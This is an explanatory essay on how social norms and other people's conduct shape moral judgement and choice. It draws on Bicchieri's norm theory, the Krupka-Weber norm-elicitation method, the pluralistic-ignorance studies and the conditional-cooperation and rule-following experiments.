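# How Social Norms, Group Membership and the Conduct of Others Shape Moral Judgement and Choice

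## What it means for a moral decision to depend on other people

People seldom decide what is right, or whether to do it, without some idea of what others do and think. Psychologists, economists and philosophers study this influence mostly under the heading of social norms, the informal rules that groups maintain without courts or police. They disagree about how much such rules matter. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), blames much of the disagreement on the word "norm", which people use for common behaviour, shared standards, private principles and laws. People conform to each of these for different reasons, so a prediction that works for one can fail for another.

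A man comes to a pedestrian crossing late in the evening. The light is red and the street is empty, and three strangers beside him walk across. What he does next is his conduct. His view of whether it is wrong to cross is a moral judgement, which is a verdict that an act or person is right, wrong, good or bad, whether or not the judge acts on it. If he thinks he ought to wait but would like to get home sooner, he also makes a moral choice, meaning what a person does when right conduct conflicts with self-interest, or when two moral demands conflict. What he says may not match his judgement. He may tell his daughter that one must never cross on red, or tell his friends that only a fool waits at an empty road, while privately believing the opposite.

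What people do, what they say and what they privately believe often differ. When a man at a road crossing sees strangers cross, a camera can record whether he follows them, and a survey can collect what he is willing to say about it, but neither gives direct access to what he believes. Conformity is a change in judgement or conduct towards that of other people, caused by knowing theirs. If the man crosses, he has conformed only if he would have waited without the strangers.

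### Norms and beliefs about norms

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people in a group approve or disapprove of. The two may well conflict at the crossing, since a town can be full of people who cross on red and frown at others who do it. Descriptive norms influence people because common behaviour is evidence of what is likely to be sensible, while injunctive norms influence them through the prospect of a sanction, which is any response that rewards or penalises conduct, such as a frown or a fine.

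People usually do what they approve of, which makes behaviour and approval hard to separate in practice. Thøgersen adds in *Social Norms* that when people see everyone doing something, they suppose that everyone approves of it, and when they know that everyone approves of something, they suppose that everyone does it.

He also stresses that people respond to a norm as they perceive it, which may differ from the actual norm. An empirical expectation is a person's belief about what others do, while a normative expectation is a person's belief about what others think one ought to do. Both can be badly wrong. Bicchieri cites interviews with Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, all of whom said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would.

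Errors of this sort can keep a rule in force. Ten people waiting at the empty crossing may each think it silly to wait, but each sees the other nine waiting and wrongly concludes that they take the light seriously. This is pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people reject a norm in private but believe that most others accept it.

### Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm

Loosely put, a social norm is a rule that enough people prefer to follow provided that others follow it and think it should be followed. The exact version stands in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's book. It concerns a rule R, a population P and a type of situation S in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who meet these conditions:

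1. *Contingency.* The person knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. *Conditional preference.* The person prefers to conform to R in such situations, on condition that he holds two beliefs:
   - (a) *Empirical expectations.* He believes that enough people in P conform to R.
   - (b) *Normative expectations.* He believes that enough people in P expect him to conform, in the sense that they think he has an obligation to. Some people need a stronger belief, which Bicchieri labels (b′): that those others also prefer him to conform and may sanction him.

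A rule can be a social norm even when nobody follows it, because people may be willing to follow it only if others do, and not currently believe that others do. Bicchieri therefore counts conditional followers separately from actual followers. She gives the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Turnbull described in 1972. They mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and thereby create a debt. The norm of reciprocity explains why they worked at night, even though an observer would have seen no reciprocity.

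"Enough" has no fixed value either. Each person has a threshold, and what counts is whether he believes that the others have passed it.

Bicchieri uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to make the mechanism precise. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. A player who cares only about the payoff defects whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A norm follower who holds both beliefs prefers mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and lastly being cheated. Her best move is now to match the other player's, so the norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem.

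A follower cannot see which kind of player she faces. She cooperates if she thinks the other player is likely enough to be a follower too, and she lowers that estimate when somebody defects. On this account, cooperation in repeated experiments starts high and then collapses because a few defections end everyone else's empirical expectation that others will cooperate. Economists use the term "conditional cooperator" for someone who contributes more to a common good when others contribute more.

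### Habits, conventions and moral rules

Suppose the man at the crossing waits. Whether the strangers could have changed his mind depends on why he waits.

The man may be waiting out of habit. Bicchieri's examples of habit are brushing one's teeth and wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter. Her neighbours expect her to wear a coat, but she would wear one whatever they expected or wore themselves, because it is cold. Similarly, a man who waits out of habit would wait whatever the three strangers did or expected.

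It may be convention. With a convention, such as driving on the right, each person does best by doing what the others do, so nobody has to sacrifice anything. Empirical expectations are enough to keep it going, and a convention that nobody follows has simply ended, which is not true of a social norm. Traffic lights at a busy junction look like this. But Bicchieri points out that traffic rules tend to harden into social norms, because a breach endangers other people and they blame the offender for it. On an empty street the danger has gone and some of the blame may remain, which makes the case awkward to classify. (There is also a law, of course. Bicchieri keeps the term "social norm" for informal rules, and in many towns the law and the informal rule about empty streets probably differ.)

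Or he may hold a moral rule that does not depend on others. Bicchieri says that she has good reasons not to kill people she dislikes, and that she would still have them in a world without rules or rights. Someone who believed just as firmly that one must obey the law would wait even if the whole town crossed. To an observer he would look exactly like the man who waits out of habit, but he would judge that the people who crossed did wrong, while the man of habit might have no opinion of them.

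Bicchieri claims only that moral rules *demand* unconditional commitment, at least in principle. She concedes in a footnote that people who lived with daily murder, including concentration camp survivors and SS officers, have described how their firmest principles gave way. She also holds that the distinction depends on the person's attitude rather than the content of the rule. Three people can therefore wait at the same kerb, one from habit, one because of a social norm and one on principle. Telling them apart requires knowing what each would do if he came to believe that others no longer waited, or that nobody minded.

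### Why other people's conduct carries weight

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) distinguished two kinds of social influence, and most later work relies on this distinction. Informational influence leads people to accept information from others as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads people to conform to expectations, whether those of others or their own. The two usually occur together, but people can say what they do not believe to please a group, and they can believe an opponent they have no wish to please.

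The strangers who cross may know that no car ever comes round that bend at night, or that the local police ignore pedestrians, so their crossing may give the man information about the risks. It is also a clue to what people here expect, and they may think waiting is prim. Their expectations influence him only if he cares about meeting them, either because he finds them reasonable or because he wants to belong and avoid ridicule.

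Pedestrians give a mixture of reasons for doing what others do. The participants in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* described crossing when others cross and waiting when others wait. One said that people who cross while their friends stay behind "feel a little stupid". Several said that crossing with a group is safer because drivers see a group more easily. This reason fits neither of Deutsch and Gerard's categories very well, since the others' conduct reduces the risk more than it informs the pedestrian about it.

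### When nobody is watching

Suppose the man comes back the next night and nobody else is there. Whether he behaves the same way is a good test of which reason he acted on the first time.

If the man learned from the strangers that the crossing is safe, he will still cross when he is alone. If he crossed only to avoid looking odd, he no longer has that reason, and he does whatever he would have done before he met them. Bicchieri makes the same division among people who comply with a norm. Some comply because they fear punishment or want to please, and both motives depend on somebody noticing. Others accept the expectation as legitimate and go on complying in private. She argues that a norm survives anonymity only if there are enough of these people. But their compliance is still conditional. If the man waits because he thinks it fair that everyone should, he may feel free to cross after seeing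 three people do so, even when he is alone.

Bicchieri argues that people feel guilty only about violating expectations they think are legitimate, so guilt can't always enforce a norm when nobody else can. A man whom everybody lies to would feel no guilt about lying back, even if he knew that they expected the truth from him. This is a thought experiment and not a finding, though it seems right about most people.

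*Why do people follow social norms?* (Gross and Vostroknutov, 2022) reviews the other explanations for compliance. People's concern for how others see them cannot explain why they comply when no one else will see it. Internalised rules and the wish to think well of oneself can, but without further assumptions, neither explains why the same person keeps a rule one day and breaks it another depending on what others do. Explaining that requires preferences that depend on others' conduct or beliefs, which Bicchieri's conditions describe.

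Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the influences by experiment. They gave 101 students the psychologist Solomon Asch's line-matching task, in which the other participants sometimes all give the same plainly wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the others went along with an average of 7.08 wrong answers. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button still went along with an average of 5.92. Deutsch and Gerard attribute most of this remaining conformity to students treating the others' answers as information, although they admit that some students had not understood that their own answers were anonymous. They told another fifteen students, also behind partitions, that they were part of a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students went along with an average of 12.47 wrong answers, and seven of them mentioned a sense of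 obligation to the others.

So anonymity did not remove normative influence, and even a weak sense of membership doubled the errors. This is odd, because a student who repeated an answer he thought wrong was hurting his team's chances. The design cannot rule out that the prize also made the others seem more careful and so more believable. In another condition, students first wrote their own answer on an erasable pad that nobody else would see, and this cut the anonymous errors from 5.92 to 3.90.

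*Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* reports that at real crossings in France, 67 percent of pedestrians crossed on red when nobody stood near them, against 41.9 percent when other pedestrians were present. In Japan the figures were 6.9 and 2.1 percent. The researchers favour group pressure as the explanation. That is plausible, but busy crossings may also have more cars, and this comparison cannot rule out traffic as the cause. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, found that 55 to 70 percent of people obeyed an arbitrary and costly traffic-light rule even when alone and anonymous.

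### What a prediction has to settle

To predict what the man will do, we have to know which norm he has in mind at that moment. Cialdini and colleagues argue that a norm guides people mainly while their attention is on it. In a parking garage, they watched whether visitors dropped a handbill left on their windscreen onto the floor. When the floor was already littered, 54 percent of visitors who had seen a stranger drop a handbill did the same, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. When the floor was clean, seeing the stranger litter had the opposite effect, and 6 percent littered compared with 14 percent. If visitors had simply been imitating the stranger, both figures would have risen. The researchers attribute the pattern to the stranger drawing attention to the floor, and so to what most people had done. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, but the overall pattern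 is.

It also matters whose conduct a person has seen. The conduct of three colleagues would matter to him in cases where that of three strangers might not. Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, and the same dress code can be an optional fashion in an office and a test of loyalty in a street gang. The people whose conduct and approval matter to someone in a given situation are his reference group. They often belong to his in-group, the group he counts as his own, rather than to an out-group, a group he does not belong to.

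The strength of the effect is harder to determine than its direction. In the simplest case, Bicchieri's stag hunt, a hunter who joins the others gets 2 if they keep to the plan and 0 if they desert, and he can always catch a hare alone for 1. If he thinks they will keep to the plan with probability p, joining is worth 2p, so he joins when p is at least one half. Real payoffs include shame and approval, whose values are not given, and the thresholds differ from person to person.

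Finally, the prediction may concern judgement or choice, and an accurate prediction of one can be a poor guide to the other. Bicchieri describes a country where many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids it, yet bribery is common and tolerated. We cannot infer from a citizen's condemnation of bribery whether he will bribe an official. Similarly, the man may cross with the three strangers and still think all four did wrong.

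## Finding out which norm a group holds

To find out which norm a group holds, a researcher has to decide whose opinions matter, ask those people about several things that are easy to confuse, and then change what some of them believe to see whether they act differently. Observation alone is not enough because, for example, counting the people who wait at a red light does not show whether they follow a norm or a habit.

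### What to ask, and in what order

Researchers need to identify the reference group first, because every later question has to name it. If a man cares only about his neighbours' views on crossing, his answers about the rest of the country may be accurate but useless for predicting what he will do. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a page about surveys that psychology students run on their own campus, notes that a group's actual attitude is an average over its members, so the sample also has to represent the group.

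The next step is to record conduct, personal opinion, empirical expectations and normative expectations separately. At the crossing, the questions might look like this:

| What to record | Question | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | How many people wait when the road is empty? | A count at the kerb |
| Personal opinion | Do you think it is wrong to cross on red when the road is empty? | The same question in a form that hides individual answers |
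| Empirical expectation | Out of 100 people in this town, how many wait? | The count |
| Normative expectation | Out of 100 people in this town, how many think it is wrong to cross? | The opinions those people gave |

Questions about both kinds of expectation have correct answers, so the researcher can pay people for guessing well. Questions about personal opinions have no correct answers, and people may want to hide what they think, so the researcher has to make the responses anonymous.

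The answers are most useful when compared. If nearly everyone waits but hardly anyone expects disapproval, people probably wait out of habit or because of the law. If few people disapprove of crossing but most believe that others disapprove, the town is in pluralistic ignorance.

Finally, the researcher has to test whether the expectations affect behaviour. People who think that everyone waits probably tend to wait themselves, but this is weak evidence, because people who wait may simply assume that others do too. On Bicchieri's definition, a social norm requires a preference that depends on expectations. So the researcher tells a randomly chosen half of the sample how many people actually wait, or how many actually disapprove, and compares how the two halves behave. The researcher should then ask about both expectations again, because a figure about one can shift the other. If the figure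 shifts the expectation but nobody acts differently, then whatever people say about the rule, it is probably not a social norm for them.

### Paying people to match one another

Disapproval comes in degrees, which a count of the people who disapprove doesn't capture. For example, arriving five minutes late at a funeral is worse than at a bar. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a way to measure the whole range.

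The experimenter gives respondents a description of a situation and a list of everything that the person in it could do. The respondents rate whether society would see each action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. At the end, the experimenter picks one action at random and pays a bonus to everyone who gave it the most common rating in the session. The bonus was $5 in Pittsburgh and $10 in Michigan. The respondents never take part in the situation themselves.

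A respondent may privately see nothing wrong with keeping money that he could share. If he expects most people in the room to rate this as very inappropriate, his best chance of earning the bonus is to give that rating too. The others have the same incentive, so each respondent is trying to guess what the rest will guess. The payment rule doesn't favour any particular rating, since everyone would collect the bonus if they all ticked "somewhat appropriate" for everything. To coordinate, they need something that they all know and know that the others know. A shared understanding of how one ought to behave can fill this role, but private opinions can't because nobody can see them. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral middle category, since respondents might have converged on it merely because it was in the middle.

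This method works only if the group broadly agrees and respondents use that agreement to match each other's ratings. They might instead match on something else, such as what they expect people to do. Krupka and Weber reply that their respondents overwhelmingly rated an even split as the most appropriate way to divide money, although most people who divide money keep more than half. If the respondents were rating what they expected people to do, they would have to be badly wrong about behaviour. I think that is a fair reply to the claim that the ratings simply reflect expected behaviour, but expectations could still influence them slightly.

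Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, tested a different worry, that people bend their ratings to suit themselves. Ratings were stable across people who divided the money, people who received it and people with no stake. Krupka and Weber also mention later work in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when trying to match American students than when trying to match people from home. Students who only reported their own opinions would have had no reason to give different ratings.

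An average rating can hide disagreement within a group. In Krupka and Weber's data, giving away all of one's $10 has an average rating of 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would suggest mild approval, but 43 percent of respondents rated it very appropriate and 26 percent very inappropriate. The spread of the ratings shows that the group has no settled view of such generosity.

### From ratings to a prediction

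Krupka and Weber assume that people care about money and about acting appropriately, and they write the value of an action *a* as

u(a) = V(money from a) + γN(a)

Here V is how much the person values the money, N(a) is the average rating of the action (from −1 to 1), and γ (gamma) is how much the person cares about that rating. Someone with a γ of zero always takes the most money.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A woman has $10 and can either keep it all or split it evenly with a stranger. Respondents rate keeping it all at −0.8 and splitting it at +0.9. To keep things simple, let V equal the money itself. Keeping is then worth 10 − 0.8γ to her, and splitting is worth 5 + 0.9γ. She splits if

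5 + 0.9γ > 10 − 0.8γ, that is, if γ > 5/1.7, or about 2.9.

With a γ of 2 she keeps the money, since keeping it scores 8.4 and splitting it scores 6.8. With a γ of 4 she splits it, since splitting now scores 8.6 and keeping scores 6.8. The distance between the two ratings determines how large γ must be before she shares. If respondents became more tolerant of keeping everything and rated it −0.1 instead of −0.8, she would need a γ above 5.

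Krupka and Weber tested the idea on two versions of the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide money with another. In the standard version the decider starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the "bully" version both start with $5, and the decider can give or take up to $5. Every final division is possible in both versions, but some divisions that require giving in one require taking in the other. A total of 199 people rated the actions, each seeing only one of the two versions:

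| Decider's money, other's money | Rating in the standard version | Rating in the bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Taking looks worse than failing to give, and the difference is largest for divisions between taking everything and splitting evenly. So the bully version should produce more even splits. People who do not split evenly should also be more inclined to take everything, because leaving the other person a few dollars improves the rating by less than in the standard version. Both predictions held when 106 other students made the choice anonymously with real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17 percent split evenly in the standard version and 37 percent in the bully version. Among those who gave less than half, 40 percent left the other person with nothing in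 the standard version and 52 percent did so in the bully version.

From these choices Krupka and Weber estimate that people would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate rather than something very inappropriate. Those two ratings lie two units apart, so this corresponds to a γ of about 2.8 in the terms of the invented example. With the real ratings, a person needs a γ of about 3.0 to prefer the even split to keeping everything in the standard version, and only about 2.7 in the bully version. Someone with the average γ would therefore keep the $10 in one version and split it in the other, with the same money at stake and the same attitude to norms. (Krupka and Weber's statistical model also lets people choose with some randomness, so it yields shares of people and no sharp switch.)

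The same approach accounts for an older finding. In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, sharing fell by about half when deciders could leave with $10 without the other person ever hearing of the game. Krupka and Weber's respondents rated leaving this way at −0.07 and staying but keeping everything at −0.80.

The weights are less stable than the formula implies. In an experiment with $5 at stake, people were estimated to give up only $2.67 for appropriate conduct, and weights from the $10 games predicted more fairness in $5 games than people showed. Krupka and Weber expect that much higher stakes would need different weights again. The formula also has no term for what other people do, so it predicts that someone who learned that everyone else keeps the money would choose as before unless the ratings changed. This is hard to reconcile with Bicchieri's conditional followers. Dictator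 games are also a weak test of the formula, because nobody in them has to anticipate anyone else's move.

### When a group is wrong about itself

Paying people to match others' answers rewards them for reporting what they expect others to say. If they all misjudge one another's opinions in the same way, their answers will still match and they will earn the bonus. Those answers may be what a researcher needs to predict conduct, since people act on what they believe. But they won't reveal what the group's members want, so researchers need to ask about personal opinions separately.

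The classic example is student drinking. Prentice and Miller's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993) reports four studies at Princeton that compared students' own attitudes with their estimates of other students' attitudes. The researchers asked students how comfortable they felt with drinking habits on campus and, as Grown and Flown's *Are College and Drinking as Inextricably Linked as We Think?* describes, how comfortable the average undergraduate felt. Students typically believed that they were less comfortable than the average student. They cannot all be right, since they are the students being averaged. They made the same mistake about their own friends.

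Prentice and Miller also followed attitudes over a semester, and the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they wrongly believed in, while the women's did not. Students might have understated their comfort to impress the researchers, but that would not obviously produce this shift. Still, nobody had randomly given the men their mistaken belief, and men may get used to campus drinking for other reasons. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance*, observe that many studies had linked students' drinking to their perceptions of their peers, but few had directly tested whether the perceptions cause the drinking.

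Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, ran such a test on a different norm. In Saudi Arabia, husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives take a job. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average man knew half of the others in the room. Each man said anonymously on his phone whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then guessed how many of the others had said yes. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.

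Of these men, 87 percent said yes. On average they guessed that 63 percent of the others had. The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session, and offered everyone a choice between a $5 gift card and signing up their wives for a service that matches women with jobs. Without the figure, 23 percent chose the service, and with it 32 percent did. The increase came from men who had guessed too low. Among them sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 percent, while men who had guessed too high showed no significant change. (The difference between these two groups of men is itself not statistically significant, so it is only suggestive.)

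Three to five months later, the researchers reached about three quarters of the men by phone. Among men who had seen the true figure, 16 percent said that their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the others. The share who said their wives had interviewed for a job was also higher, at 6 percent compared with 1 percent. The share who said their wives were employed outside the home was 9 percent compared with 7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. All these figures rely on the husbands' reports, and some of the later effect may come from the job service rather than a lasting change in what the men believed.

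The researchers also checked whether men said yes just to please them. In a national survey of about 1,500 married men, 82 percent said yes when asked directly. Another group saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Only some of the lists included the statement about women, so the difference between the average counts gives the share who agreed with it, without revealing any individual's answer. That share was 80 percent.

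The figure may have changed the men's own opinions as well as their beliefs about others. This is harder to rule out because the researchers didn't ask for those opinions again. But the effect was the same size among men who had already been in favour, so persuasion is unlikely to be the main explanation.

On average, the men in the Saudi sessions guessed that a majority agreed with them but underestimated its size, so the case does not quite fit the usual definition of pluralistic ignorance. This error can still matter because, on Bicchieri's account, each person has a threshold. A man who wants three quarters of his neighbours on his side will not act if he believes only 63 percent are. When the researchers later asked about the neighbourhood in general, the men who had never seen the true figure put support at only 44 percent, which does fit the definition.

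The wording of a question can also change what a survey shows about a norm. In the Saudi experiment, 65 percent of the men at first said that their wives were employed, which surprised the researchers. When they asked specifically about work outside the home, the figure for the same period was 8 percent, because most of the employed wives were working from home. Wording matters just as much for questions about opinions. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, which reports a survey of students at King Saud University, largely reproduces the underestimate when it uses the experiment's questions, but finds very different patterns when the questions are about how women's work affects the family. A man can believe that women should be allowed to work and also that his neighbours would think less of a mother who does.

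### Hypothetical answers and cheap opinions

The largest study of this kind concerns climate change. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Most national samples had about 1,000 people, and interviewers reached them by telephone in rich countries and in person in poor ones, according to a University of Bonn release, *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024). Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that 43 percent of their compatriots would say the same, according to Our World in Data, and they guessed too low in every country.

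Andre and colleagues describe this as pluralistic ignorance. But saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying, and some of the 69 percent would presumably not pay when asked for the money. If respondents were guessing how many people would actually pay, 43 percent might be closer to the truth than 69. The supplement to *Globally representative evidence* addresses part of this problem by comparing answers to the 1 percent question with real donations to a climate charity in an earlier sample of 2,000 people. That comparison can show whether people who say yes also donate more, but not whether they would give up 1 percent of their income year after year.

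The Saudi researchers checked this better by asking one group of men to guess what others had answered and a second group to guess what others truly believed. The two groups' guesses were almost the same, so the men were not simply discounting their neighbours' answers as insincere.

A more mundane explanation is that people are bad at guessing percentages. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, note that people generally overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. If 87 percent of a group agree on something, there is much more room to guess too low than too high, so a gap can appear even if nobody has mistaken ideas about their neighbours. This probably accounts for part of the gap in all such surveys. It doesn't explain everything in Saudi Arabia, where men who said they discussed women's work very often with friends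 and relatives were off by only 4 percentage points, against 40 for men who discussed it very rarely. Nor does it undermine the experiment, which can still test whether correcting a belief changes what people do, however they came by that belief.

For climate change, correcting the belief has done much less. Geiger and colleagues asked 3,653 adults in 11 countries how many of their compatriots believe that humans are causing climate change. People underestimated the share in every country, by between 7.5 percent (Indonesia) and 20.8 percent (Brazil). Telling them the true national figure had almost no effect on their willingness to change how they live or on their support for government action. At best it made them very slightly more willing to voice their opinion. Earlier studies had found larger effects, but Geiger and colleagues point out that many of those studies used invented figures,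 which can exaggerate the consensus and so the effect of announcing it.

This experiment differs from the Saudi one in several ways, any of which might explain the results. The Saudi men learned about people from their neighbourhood, many of whom they knew, while Geiger's respondents learned about a whole country. A wife's job is also visible to the neighbours, who may gossip about it. Perhaps most important, the Saudi men learned what others approve of, while Geiger's respondents learned what others believe about the causes of climate change. Such a belief is not a normative expectation, since a person can accept the science without thinking that anybody ought to fly less. A closer comparison would be an experiment in which people learned how many of their neighbours think they should fly less.

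## Predicting how observed conduct changes what people do

In the Saudi and climate experiments, researchers told people one true figure and observed how they responded. To predict how people would respond to a different figure, we need to know how their conduct changes as the share of others who comply rises from none to all. Economists first measured this in games where players could pay for something that benefits the whole group.

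### Giving more when others give more

In the standard public goods game, four people receive 20 tokens each. They can keep their tokens or put some into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Someone who contributes g tokens therefore earns

20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

Contributing a token costs the giver a net 0.6 tokens and earns the group 1.6. Each person ends up with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If one person keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that person ends up with 44 and the other three get 24 each.

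To find out who gives more when others do, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich make two decisions. Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. Each then filled in a table with 21 rows, stating how much he or she would give for every average amount that the other three group members might contribute. A die roll then selected one student in each group whose table would count, while the other three gave the amounts they had first chosen. If those three had chosen 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average would be 6, and the fourth student would give the amount in her row for 6.

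Because any row could end up counting, students had an incentive to fill in every row honestly. They also played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation for generosity.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators. Thirteen (30 percent) were free riders, who wrote zero in every row. Six more roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less, and three fitted none of these patterns. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same method with 140 students and got similar shares: 55 percent conditional cooperators, 23 percent free riders, 12 percent whose giving rose and then fell, and 10 percent unclassifiable. Both samples were students in Zurich, so I would not rely on the exact shares elsewhere.

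Most of the students classed as conditional cooperators contributed a little less than the others did. Only four of the 22 in the first experiment matched the others exactly, and just 11.9 percent of all the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were higher than what the others gave.

### Why cooperation decays

This shading has large effects when people play repeatedly. Fischbacher and Gächter's 140 students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and each time they said how much they expected the others to give. Contributions and expectations fell in all six sessions.

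In an earlier experiment by the economist James Andreoni, contributions recovered when the game restarted. People who had learned that keeping their tokens earns more would have had no reason to start giving again, so such learning alone does not seem to explain why the students gave less over time. Bicchieri blames the decline on a few defectors, but Fischbacher and Gächter find that it would happen even in a group with no free riders, as long as people give somewhat less than they expect from others.

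An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose everybody gives 80 percent of what they expect the others to give, and they start by expecting 10 tokens. They all give 8 in the first round. If they then expect the others to repeat what they gave in the previous round, they give 6.4 in the second round, about 5 in the third and about 1 by the tenth. Nobody intended this decline, and it happens even though each person was always willing to give nearly as much as they expected from the others.

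Real expectations change more slowly than those in the example. Fischbacher and Gächter found that a student's new expectation lay between the old one and what the others had just given. If it is exactly halfway between the two, the people in the example still give about 3 tokens in the tenth round. Slower learning delays the collapse in giving, but giving still collapses unless people give exactly as much as they expect others to give.

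The students' tables also predicted what they did in the ten rounds, though imperfectly. Their contributions followed their expectations of others more closely than the tables implied, so the tables understate how much people respond to one another.

### A rule that helps nobody

Contributing to a common project is generous as well as cooperative, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from respect for a rule. The traffic-light experiments by Gächter and colleagues removed generosity as a motive. Their 14,034 participants, mostly Americans recruited online, moved a circle across a screen to a red light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 money units, worth $1, and lost one unit per second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The instructions said that participants would earn most by going as fast as possible, and also that the rule was to wait for green.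 There was no penalty for breaking the rule.

Although waiting cost participants about half of their possible earnings, 70 percent waited. When the researchers first asked questions that made participants calculate the cost of waiting, 58 percent waited. Replacing the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, which have no association with roads, made little difference (60 percent waited).

Gächter and colleagues distinguish four motives for following a rule: respect for the rule itself, material incentives such as fines, expectations about what others do and approve of, and concern for people whom a violation would hurt. In the basic task nobody is hurt and the incentives favour going, so only respect and expectations can explain why people wait. Another set of experiments added the remaining motives one at a time:

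| Situation | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| The rule alone | 55% |
| Going early also cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| ...and carries a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| ...and carries a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% |

A small risk of punishment had almost no effect, and a large one added 16 points, less than one might expect given that going early was by then clearly not worth the risk.

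The researchers borrowed the contribution table method to separate respect from expectations. They asked some participants whether they would wait if 0–20 percent of others waited, if 21–40 percent did, and so on. They asked different participants the same questions about the share of people who disapprove of going early.

| | Others' conduct | Others' disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 20% | 19% |
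| Never wait | 34% | 29% |
| Wait once enough others do, or disapprove | 31% | 30% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% | 22% |
| Share waiting in the lowest fifth | 28.5% | 35.2% |
| Share waiting in the highest fifth | 56% | 56% |

The people in the third row, who make up less than a third of the sample, are conditional followers in Bicchieri's sense. About half of the participants would do the same thing whatever they learned about others, so announcing how other people behave would not change what they do.

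Some participants may have waited to please the experimenter, who had set an arbitrary rule. Gächter and colleagues reply that a rule is a demand, so they wanted to study how people respond to demands. I accept this for rules that an authority sets, but find it less convincing for norms that nobody announced. Gächter's team ran most of the experiments between 2014 and 2018 and did not preregister them, although other researchers have found similar rates of compliance in other samples.

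### Watching others wait or go

Another experiment tested the effect of watching other people, rather than answering a question about them. Participants did the task once alone and then again with up to six other circles on the screen, which replayed the moves of earlier participants. The researchers varied how many circles there were and how many of them went through on red.

Seventy-seven percent of those who did the second attempt alone waited. Obedient peers raised this figure slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. One rule-breaker among two or more peers lowered it by about 8 percentage points. When all six peers broke the rule, 55 percent waited.

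Gächter and colleagues conclude that the proportion of rule-breakers matters, not their number. That fits the results for groups in which everyone broke the rule, where one peer out of one had about as much effect as six out of six. It fits less well with the 8-point drop, which was about the same whether one of two peers or one of six broke the rule. Perhaps the first violation has an effect of its own, because it shows that breaking the rule is a real option.

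The effect also persisted in a third attempt, when people were alone again. Each additional percentage point of violations they had seen among their peers raised their own rate of going early by 0.12 percentage points.

Bicchieri and Xiao summarised what happens when conduct and approval conflict in the title of a 2009 paper, *Do the right thing: but only if others do so*. The traffic-light experiments suggest that this is true of some people. In those experiments, the researchers paid outside observers to match one another's ratings, as Krupka and Weber did, and 90 percent rated going early as somewhat or very inappropriate. Participants who watched six peers go early were therefore seeing people do what most people disapprove of. Waiting fell by 22 points among these participants, but more than half still waited.

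Approval can also change. Among 490 new participants, seeing others break the rule made going early seem less inappropriate but did not change the rating of waiting. Other people's conduct can therefore enter Krupka and Weber's formula by changing the ratings.

### Where compliance would settle

The conditional answers make it possible to estimate what would happen if people kept observing one another. Take the midpoints of the lowest and highest fifths, which are 10 and 90 percent. As believed compliance rises by those 80 points, actual compliance rises from 28.5 to 56 percent, or by about 0.34 points for each point of belief. A straight line through both ends gives

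actual compliance = 25 + 0.34 × believed compliance.

Suppose people start by believing that 60 percent of others wait, which was the observers' median guess. The line predicts that 46 percent will wait. If everyone sees this and updates their beliefs, 41 percent wait next time, then 39, and the rate settles near 38 percent, where the share who wait matches what people expect. If they had started by believing that nobody waits, the rate would have climbed to the same point through 25, 34 and 37 percent.

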